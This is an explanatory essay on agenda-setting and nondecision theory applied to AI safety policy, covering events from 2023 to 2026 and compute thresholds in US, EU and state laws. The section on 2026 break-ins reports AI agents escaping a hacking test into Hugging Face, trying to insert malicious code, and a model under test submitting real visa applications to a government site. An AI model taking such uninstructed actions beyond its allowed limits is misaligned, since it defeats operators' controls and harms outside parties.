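# Agenda-setting, nondecisions and invisible influence in AI safety policy

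## Power before the vote: background and terms

Agenda-setting is the stage of politics before a vote, when some questions reach officials for decision and others never do. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about how much power lies in that stage and how researchers could detect it. AI policy poses the same problem. Since 2023, governments have begun to ask the companies that build the largest AI models how much computation they used for training. The orders and laws containing this question are dated and signed, but no vote or minutes record who first persuaded an official, months or years earlier, that it was worth asking.

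### The question and the people around it

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well at some task, such as predicting the next word in a text. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this process uses. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, which is a speed. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about four months. Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute, so a government that wants the actual figure has to ask the developer.

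A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as a duty to report the training run. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. A threshold set in FLOP stays the same until someone changes the law, even as frontier models become more capable.

The companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have money, lobbyists and much of the technical knowledge that officials lack, though they do not always want the same rules. *AI safety advocates* are the researchers, nonprofits, funders and campaigners who press governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use to make weapons or a loss of human control over it. Their main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin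 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. People move between the companies and the advocacy groups, and some share the outlook of both, so it is hard to tell whose influence is at work in a given meeting.

Other critics, many of them academics and civil rights campaigners, want governments to deal first with harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or benefits, surveillance, and the use of people's work without payment. Several regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction that suits AI companies.

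The last group is the officials themselves: legislators, civil servants, regulators and the staff who write for them. They can act on their own ideas as well as respond to pressure from others, and an official may have thought of the compute question unprompted. In *Who Governs?*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1961) complained that most theories of democracy overlooked this and treated the politician as a mere agent of voters, interest groups or an elite.

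### Counting who prevails

The modern argument about power starts with Dahl's book. He studied New Haven, Connecticut, to learn who governs a place where nearly every adult may vote but people have very unequal wealth, knowledge and access to officials. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property. If owning property gave people political control, the same few owners should have been behind one decision after another.

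Dahl picked decisions in three areas (urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' choice of candidates) and reconstructed who had done what in each. The social theorist Steven Lukes, later the best-known critic of this approach, quotes the scoring rule in *Power* (1974). For every decision, Dahl recorded who had put forward the proposal that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and whose proposal had failed. He counted the first two as successes and the third as a defeat, and ranked the people with the largest share of all successes as the most influential.

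The decisions had to be ones on which people disagreed. Nelson Polsby, a fellow defender of the method whom Lukes also quotes, argued that open conflict comes closest to an experimental test of who can affect outcomes. The reasoning is sound within limits. In an earlier article, Dahl had described power as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. If A and B already want the same thing, the outcome cannot show that A got B to do anything.

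By this count, very few citizens of New Haven had much direct influence, and the leaders in one area were mostly not leaders in others. Political scientists call such a finding "pluralist". Dahl thought that political resources in the city were still unequal but were no longer concentrated in the same hands, so that one person had money, another had votes and a third held office.

### What the count leaves out

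A hypothetical town council settles three disputes in a year. The teachers ask for a new school roof and get it, over the shopkeepers' objections. The shopkeepers block a cycling club's plan to close the high street to cars. The quarry company asks for a cheaper water rate and loses. A researcher who counts wins and losses would rank the quarry company among the weakest parties in town.

Suppose that dust from the quarry settles on the houses downwind. In the spring a councillor drafted a limit on dust, but remembered that the quarry employs a third of the town and never introduced it. The company made no threat and may not know that the draft exists. Nobody proposed or vetoed anything in public, so a tally of public proposals and vetoes would omit the councillor's decision, the most important event of that year.

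The draft in the drawer shows that an issue existed and went no further, but it doesn't show why. The councillor may have looked into the matter and found the dust harmless, or concluded that the neighbours would rather have the jobs. In either case, the company did not prevail over anyone. The councillor may not be a reliable source on the reason, either.

In New Haven, Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents who lent their names to his redevelopment programme. The commission neither started nor vetoed proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. He also remarked that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would accept. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) put the two observations together and pointed out that the evidence would fit equally well if the commission were so powerful that Lee never proposed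 anything it would dislike.

In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both when they win a decision and when they uphold values and procedures that keep awkward issues from coming up. When the second kind of power works best, they argued, researchers have no decision on a specific issue to study. They called the mechanism the *mobilisation of bias*, a phrase borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider for the rules, norms and routines that let some issues into politics and keep others out. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of confining decisions to safe issues. Critics doubted that anyone could observe this practice, and the dispute has its own literature.

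Lukes thought this account was still too narrow. In their later work, Bachrach and Baratz required a grievance, even one that its holders kept quiet, before a researcher could speak of power. But the families downwind of the quarry might never have minded the dust, because their parents lived with it and nobody has told them that a town could be otherwise. Lukes argued that the most effective power is the power "to prevent people, to whatever degree, from having grievances", by shaping what they notice and want, so their silence does not prove consent. A researcher who accepts this argument must say what the families would want if nobody had shaped their wants, and Lukes concedes that such claims can sound patronising.

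| Face of power | What the powerful party does | What a researcher may find | An example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: winning decisions | Gets its way on a question that is up for decision | Votes, vetoes, public positions | In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that the legislature had passed |
| Second: controlling which issues are decided | Keeps a question from coming up | A shelved draft, a complaint that nobody took up, the terms of a consultation | A ministry consults on how developers should report training compute and never on whether they should train larger models |
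| Third: shaping what people want or believe | Leads others to want what suits it | Sometimes only the belief itself | Officials come to see AI as a race that their country must win, and lose any wish to slow it |

The veto is real, but the table simplifies it. Under Dahl's rule, the success is the governor's, because he vetoed the bill. Several large AI companies had opposed it, but a researcher can credit them with the result only after showing that they influenced him. The other two examples are invented. They happen to favour the companies, but similar examples could favour safety advocates. If advocates fill a consultation with questions about catastrophe, it may have no room for questions about biased hiring software. If officials come to believe that catastrophe is the main thing to fear from AI, they may stop wanting rules on hiring software.

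The scheme of three faces is also unfair to Dahl. The political scientist David Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence, that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them, and that the book itself contains instances of the second and third faces. Dahl did write in it that leaders "also shape preferences", and he admitted that this made the influence of leaders and of voters very hard to tell apart. His critics can still fairly complain that his tally could not count this shaping of preferences.

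### Unrecorded, secret, improper

Writers use "invisible influence" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about AI policy often shift from one meaning to another.

Most influence is invisible only in the sense that it leaves no record. For example, an official might read a published paper on training compute and mention it to a colleague, and half a year later a question about compute appears in a draft. Nobody hid the connection, but nobody wrote it down, and the official may have forgotten the paper by the time a researcher asks. Briefings from companies and nonprofits can go unrecorded in the same way.

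Dahl tested the hypothesis that New Haven's leading businessmen secretly settled policy among themselves in clubs and private houses. He rejected it because none of the fifty prominent citizens he and his colleagues interviewed hinted at such a group, and several years of research turned up no clue to one. He also noted that in cities where a hidden elite supposedly did rule, scholars and journalists had found it without much trouble. This is a strong argument against a conspiracy, since some conspirators will talk, but a weak one against influence that goes unrecorded without anyone hiding it. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a dominant group may be unaware of its own dominance because nobody has ever seriously challenged it, in which case its members would have no secret to reveal in an interview.

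Lukes (2012), in a short encyclopedia entry, goes further and calls power "arguably the more effective the less perceptible its workings". That may be true, but it is a dangerous premise for research because a writer who relies on it can treat every missing document as a further sign of power, and then no finding could count against the claim.

Secrecy can also occur on a smaller scale, without a conspiracy. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished influence, in which A changes B's course without threatening severe penalties, from manipulation, in which A disguises the nature and source of a demand so that B does not know it is being made. They used "power" for compliance under threat and "authority" for compliance that B gives because the demand seems reasonable by B's own values. An advocate has authority if her argument convinces a minister, and influence if he goes along unconvinced because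 he respects her standing, though people would usually call both influence. A company exercises power if it gets its way by warning that it will move its laboratory abroad. An expert who gives evidence while concealing who pays for it comes close to manipulation. Someone reading the visitors' log could not tell which of these had taken place.

Calling influence "improper" is a judgement about rules or the public interest, and neither a missing record nor secrecy establishes it. Lukes originally defined power over others as affecting them contrary to their interests. In the second edition of his book he called this a mistake, because a person can also be powerful by serving other people's interests. So a finding that safety advocates prompted the compute question would not settle whether they served the public. Influence can also be improper when it is public. A foundation might announce on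 its website that it pays the salary of an adviser in a legislator's office, and people may still object that it buys access. *Regulatory capture*, the usual charge against the companies, means industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. To establish it, an accuser has to show both that the industry changed the policy and that the change harmed the public, and a gap in the minutes is not evidence of either.

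## How a question reaches the government agenda

The councillor kept the dust limit off the council's agenda by leaving it in a drawer. Dust may still have been on the town's agenda for years, in the sense that neighbours complained about it and the local paper printed a letter on it each week, even though it never appeared in the order of business for council meetings.

In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) distinguished the *systemic agenda* from *institutional agendas*. The systemic agenda is the set of controversies that people in a political community regard as legitimate matters for its attention. An institutional agenda, such as a court's docket or a legislature's calendar, is the set of concrete items that one decision-making body has scheduled for active and serious consideration. Cobb and Elder expected institutional agendas always to lag behind the systemic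 agenda, and to lag further in times of war, depression or technological change.

They attributed the lag partly to officials' limited time, which tends to go to old items that were never settled or must be settled again every few years. A new item needs support from at least some key decision makers, who can bargain for it with colleagues who want something else. Farmers, big firms and doctors get a hearing from decision makers more easily than the poor do, and a group's standing can matter as much as its case. The American antiwar movement won little public support while students led it, and more once business groups, military leaders, clergymen and senators joined.

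Most political scientists now use "agenda-setting" to mean getting a question onto the list that officials take seriously. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), as quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, gives the usual definition of an agenda: "the list of subjects or problems to which government officials" and people close to them are paying serious attention. Kingdon distinguished the agenda from the *alternatives*, the options that officials consider once a subject is on it. For example, "What should we do about powerful AI?" is an agenda item, while licences for developers, a duty to report training compute, voluntary promises and doing nothing are alternatives.

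According to the study guide SuperSummary, Kingdon's evidence included 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that presidents, prominent members of Congress, the parties and the press do most to set the agenda, while academics, civil servants, legislative staff and consultants, whom the public rarely sees, do most to shape the policy options. Before 2023, most AI safety advocates were also specialists whom the public rarely saw. If Kingdon's finding from 1970s Washington also applies to AI policy, they should have influenced the policy options much more than whether presidents and prime ministers began to talk about AI.

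### Three streams and a window

Kingdon explained how subjects rise on the agenda in terms of three processes, which he called streams, that run side by side and mostly independently. He adapted the idea from the "garbage can" model of decision-making in universities, in which problems, solutions and people with decisions to make drift around until some of them meet. Cairney and Jones (2016) describe what each stream contains in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, and the quarry town can illustrate them.

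The *problem stream* consists of the conditions that somebody wants officials to treat as problems. Very few get attention. Sometimes a *focusing event*, a sudden occurrence that officials find hard to ignore, draws attention to one of them, for example when a child who lives downwind of a quarry goes to hospital with damaged lungs.

The *policy stream* holds proposals. Specialists suggest, criticise and revise them, often for years, until they look workable and enough people have got used to them. An engineer at the waterworks, for example, has been recommending sprays for the quarry for a decade.

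The *politics stream* consists of whatever gives officials a motive and an opportunity to act, including the public mood, pressure from interest groups, their own beliefs and changes of government. For example, a mayor who was close to the quarry's owner loses an election.

A *policy window* is the short period in which the three come together. If the engineer had never drawn up her plan, the council would have held an angry meeting about the child and moved on. If the old mayor had won, the plan would not have been adopted. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) stresses that this timing looks strange to anyone who expects governments to identify a problem and then look for a solution. Attention passes quickly and a workable proposal takes years, so the proposal has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. The engineer, for example, may first have designed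 her sprays to cool machinery.

Kingdon called the person who joins the streams a *policy entrepreneur*. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) quotes his description of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". Mintrom (2019) quotes Kingdon's view that their defining trait is a willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a later return.

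Scholars disagree about how much influence policy entrepreneurs have. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, meaning that they depend mostly on conditions they don't control. Cairney accepts this for large systems such as the US federal government, but he points to studies of smaller countries and local governments in which entrepreneurs were more like Poseidon, able to create those conditions themselves. AI policy in early 2023 had features of both settings, because the political systems were large but only a small circle of people in each capital knew the subject.

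Kingdon's model is easy to misuse. Cairney and Jones cite a review of 311 published applications, most of which drew on Kingdon only superficially. After any success, a writer can identify a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood, and call the moment a policy window without learning who caused what. A stricter analyst would check whether each step was likely to happen without the advocates, and whether any document connects it to them.

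### The events of 2023

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can try free of charge, goes online | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4, a more capable model, follows | OpenAI |
| 22 March | An open letter asks laboratories to pause the training of larger models | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies |
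| 16 May | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI | Senator Richard Blumenthal, its chair |
| 30 May | A one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose funders included Open Philanthropy |
| 7 June | Britain announces an international summit on AI safety | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister |
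| 13 September | The president of the European Commission quotes the one-sentence statement to the European Parliament | Ursula von der Leyen |
| 30 October | A US executive order requires developers to report very large training runs | President Joe Biden |

The release of ChatGPT explains why so many people suddenly cared about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news coverage before and after the release and found a massive increase, almost certainly caused by the release, including in outlets that had barely covered AI before. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, cites earlier work in which 47 per cent of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks. Mentions of risk fell in 2020 and 2021, towards the end of the period studied, so press interest in risk had not been building steadily before the release.

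Coverage also became more cautious and even alarmist after the release, but the chatbot is a less complete explanation for this change. The letter and the statement also appeared in the months after November 2022, so comparing coverage before and after the release cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of people warning about chatbots.

The March letter was clearly the work of advocates, but they depended on OpenAI for their opportunity, publishing it eight days after GPT-4 appeared. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes their demand that all laboratories stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the advocates wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one, so the letter would count as a defeat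 in Dahl's tally.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" brought the idea of a moratorium onto what Cobb and Elder call the systemic agenda, because newspapers and politicians began to discuss it as something a reasonable person might want. The letter also publicly asked governments to track large pools of computing power, seven months before Biden's executive order on AI. That timing doesn't show whether any of the order's drafters took the idea from the letter.

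The Senate hearing is the clearest move from the systemic to an institutional agenda, because a committee scheduled it and published the witness list. ChatGPT featured prominently, and Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; an IBM executive; and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry who had signed the March letter. No safety nonprofit testified. Blumenthal raised extinction by reading out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman also proposed an agency to license the most capable models. The extinction statement cannot have prompted the hearing, which took place two weeks earlier.

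The May statement contained no proposal, so it belongs entirely to the problem stream. Its force came from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Cobb and Elder saw the same advantage of standing when senators and generals joined the students. The signatures also make credit harder to assign. A nonprofit organised the statement, but a minister may have taken it seriously because the companies' own chiefs had signed.

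Von der Leyen's speech, fifteen weeks later, shows the advocates' work more clearly than any other event in the sequence. She read out the entire sentence in her annual State of the Union address and attributed it to leading developers, academics and experts, without mentioning the nonprofit that had published it. ChatGPT alone cannot explain her choice of words. It is less clear what the quotation changed. She used it to argue for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, but in the same speech she offered European start-ups access to public supercomputers, an idea unlikely to have come from safety advocates. AI was also already on the EU's institutional agenda, because an AI bill had been before its legislature since April 2021. The events of 2023 could still change which problem people thought the bill should address and which options it contained.

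The British summit falls between these cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical paper of 2026, describes it as a meeting that Sunak convened to address existential risks. His office announced it eight days after the statement, but the statement may not have prompted it. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the statement, and the official note of that meeting lists existential threats among the risks they discussed. The companies had therefore raised the subject with him directly. The dates do not show whether advocates had raised it with the companies or with Sunak's own staff.

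The release of ChatGPT explains why AI drew so much attention, but does less to explain the focus on human extinction. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, almost any topic close to AI would have gained attention after the release. Plagiarism, jobs, copyright and biased software were all candidates, and most were more closely connected to a chatbot than extinction was. The advocates and the company chiefs who agreed with them help explain why heads of government gave so much time to extinction.

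None of this shows whether extinction risk deserved the attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI is weaker than the policy interest in it would suggest. This may be right, but it would not make AI unusual, because Cairney reports that, in general, attention to a problem does not depend on evidence of its size. That finding would also apply if officials had ignored a severe risk.

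### The reversal of 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 14 February the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, to the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies survived without "safety" in their names, and for most of that year the White House spoke of AI chiefly as a contest with China.

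A new product can draw attention to AI without settling which problem people will see in it. The simplest account of 2023, in which a startling product made governments worry, does not explain why Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after models had grown more capable. On the day he revoked it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Officials noticed it at once, and many concluded that the United States should go faster.

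The politics stream explains the American half of the reversal well. A new president had promised during his campaign to scrap the order, and he listened to companies that disliked it. It explains the British half less well, because the Labour government behind the renaming had come to office only seven months earlier on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models. The government may have been adjusting to American policy, or ministers may have decided that voters cared more about crime and national security, and the timing fits both explanations.

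The year 2025 is a useful test of advocates' strength because they had more organisations and allies than in 2022 but could not keep the policy window open. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute repeated its 2023 method with a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the White House adopted no policy in response. Advocates had more success opposing a policy. Leicht's mid-2026 essay *The Flood* describes the very broad alliance, from child safety groups to right-wing populists, that safety groups joined in the summer of 2025 to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

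Cobb and Elder's point that officials favour old agenda items helps to explain why the EU did not revoke its law. Once a law is passed with dates on which duties begin, officials come back to it without anyone having to win their attention again.

### Break-ins and a task force

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on a computer, broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. It was one of several such cases. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a proposal from the British research institute GovAI, mentions agents that infiltrated outside companies and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill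 in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

Trump had revoked Biden's order, and his views on regulation had not softened much. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that he rejected new rules in favour of a voluntary framework of outside audits and stronger internal controls, while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called warnings of existential risk alarmist. Yet on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows a 29 September order, reported in Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with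 "super intelligence".

The government acted quickly over the next fortnight. After Anthropic's disclosure, the Force announced that developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a way for laboratories to do so. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines "control incident" to cover agents that take significant uninstructed actions and so compromise an operator's controls. Long before the break-ins, safety advocates had used "loss of control" for fears of this general kind, though they usually meant something much worse than the visa case. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026),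 Clayton cited that case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

The meeting also commissioned a report on AI risk. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, list its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force had already been ordered to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role within 120 days, which would mean by about 1 February 2027. Press accounts do not make clear whether these are the same report. The charter narrows what either is likely to recommend, leaving new legislation barely among the alternatives. *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force is to look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, and that officials expect industry to remain the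 main manager of risk.

The Justice Department has since taken up the subject, announcing a task force on 5 November. Its founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The elections that week may matter more. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate the AI companies' conduct.

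### Did advocates open the window?

Advocates may have opened these policy windows themselves, since they wrote the letters, gathered the signatures and supplied the words that von der Leyen read out. Alternatively, events may have opened the windows, and advocates only had proposals ready.

A comparison of October 2025 with October 2026 suggests that events mattered more than warnings. The president was the same and prominent people were warning of catastrophe in both months, but only the later one followed a summer of break-ins. Hashim and Irwin, who cover AI policy for the newsletter Transformer, also treat the incidents and the backlash to them as the main reason why Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and began with more than $100 million, had lost its way by the autumn. This is their judgement as journalists, and they offer no polling to support it. Their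 account also includes other causes, since funds that favour safety rules were spending millions of dollars in the same races, partly with money from employees of AI companies. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* instead links lawmakers' alarm to researchers' warnings that people who build the technology believe it could kill humans within a decade. Such warnings may therefore have moved some politicians in 2026, perhaps because the break-ins had made them easier to believe.

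The advocates' behaviour points the same way. In early summer 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft bill that would have turned the strictest state laws on frontier AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Leicht, who liked the draft, infers that they expected attention to AI to keep rising and the terms on offer to improve. If he's right, the groups were betting on a wave of attention, as surfers would, and the break-ins brought one within weeks.

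Events depend on advocates more than this suggests. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of dangerous skills, and safety researchers had pressed companies for years to run such tests. An event also draws attention only once somebody reports it. GovAI notes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents breached and the AI firms themselves. One of those evaluators, Britain's AI Security Institute, exists because of the policy window of 2023.

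Proposals were also ready in places that neither reading considers. On 14 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) traces the event to the AI Action Plan, a federal directive that Trump's White House published in July 2025. NIST published the workshop's findings only in November, so the summer's events may have influenced their wording, but the workshop's date is certain. Officials in the administration that had taken "safety" out of the institute's name were already preparing for incidents before any of the break-ins became news. Advocates, companies and security specialists probably all contributed to that work, so the credit cannot go to advocates alone.

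The evidence better supports the view that events opened both policy windows, and that advocates had most effect in 2023, on how officials understood the problem. Their effect in 2026 is harder to find so far, because the break-ins themselves defined the problem. Kingdon was sceptical of attempts to trace influence further back. He thought that the search for an idea's first author never ends, since every source has a source, and that it is more useful to ask why an idea took hold when it did.

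The Force's report may allow a sharper test of these accounts than anything in 2023. A recommendation that companies must report incidents would fit every account, because the incidents, the officials' workshop and the advocates' papers would all lead to it. A recommendation for independent investigation of each serious incident would make the influence of outside proposals much harder to deny. GovAI criticises existing regimes for not requiring such investigation, and it appears in none of the ten headings in the October practices.

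## Compute thresholds: how a measure of training size entered law

Kingdon expected specialists to influence the options more than the agenda. Compute thresholds are a good test of this in AI policy because they are specific numbers. If a figure appears in a specialist's paper and later in a law, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because the figures are round powers of ten and two people could easily choose the same one independently.

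### The proposals of spring 2023

The open letter of March 2023 set its limit at GPT-4 and gave no figure in FLOP. At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman said that the amount of compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, although he would have preferred a test of what a model can do. Six days later he and two colleagues at OpenAI published an essay, *Governance of Superintelligence*, suggesting a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point. On 25 May Microsoft published a policy paper describing a compute threshold as possibly the best option then available.

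Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list both documents among the early statements of support. Most of them worked at the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit research group. They present the list as a set of examples, so someone may well have made the proposal earlier. The other entries come from scholars. On 12 July Gillian Hadfield and others called for a national registry of large models. On 20 October Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's paper on extinction risk is dated 31 October, the day after Biden signed his order, so its publication cannot have influenced the order.

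Two AI companies therefore backed the idea in public before any of the scholars on the list, which does not fit the claim that safety advocates pressed a threshold on a reluctant industry. It also does not show that the companies came up with the threshold, since their staff had been talking to the same small group of researchers for years. Neither company gave a figure in the statements that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

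### An example in an appendix

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, first appeared in July 2023. It argues for safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. The paper gives a compute threshold, but not in its main text, which suggests only that regulators might begin with models whose training used "some very large amount of computational resources".

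Under one option in the paper's appendix on legal definitions, a regulator could treat any foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) as potentially dangerous if its training took more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". The paper made no definite recommendation and described none of its options as fully satisfying. A page later, it used the same figure as an exemption. If the law plainly excluded every model below 10²⁶, academics and small firms would know that it did not concern them. A footnote estimated that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more.

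The paper has 24 authors. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, a British institute that received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Eight of the 24 had posts at AI companies: Hadfield, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere. Yonadav Shavit had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and two came from a law firm. Three of the first six people listed worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper, or an employer's endorsement of any of them.

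This paper is hard to classify as the work of either "safety advocates" or "companies". Its acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face for comments. Anyone who credits the paper with influence has to divide the credit among people with quite different interests.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model below a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous every year. They suggested that the threshold could fall automatically as new models did better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. They also recognised that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it further, past the threshold.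 To address this, they proposed some minimal conditions on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's compute. In a separate list of uncertainties, they included regulatory capture, because officials depend on companies for expertise, and the danger that licences could concentrate power in the firms that hold them.

The paper's July date alone does not prove that 10²⁶ was in print before the order, because the text in circulation is a revision dated 7 November 2023, eight days after Biden signed. Anyone arguing that the White House copied the figure would need to cite the July text.

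### The clauses

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was the first instrument with a compute threshold, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Several laws and bills followed.

| Instrument | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b)(i) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations; more than 10²³ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
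| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training computation | In force; duties on developers of these models began on 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million; also a fine-tuned version of such a model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
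| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American order used its figure to decide who had to report to the government. Its numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which she was then supposed to update regularly. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the strings of letters that stand for DNA or proteins. Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, were unsure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) whether such a threshold made sense. They pointed out that researchers know much less about how compute affects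 the abilities of biological models, and that specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general ones, which would bring many more developers under the rule.

Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act instead classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue under Article 52 that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

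The two systems count different operations. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers all the computation that improves a model before release, including generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning typically used about one per cent as much compute. That was a fair description in 2024, but leading developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers, so the choice of what to count now matters more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that it is unclear how to count FLOP for different kinds of system. Heim and Koessler recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. If regulators take that advice, these companies will have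 helped write the measurement rules for a law that applies to them.

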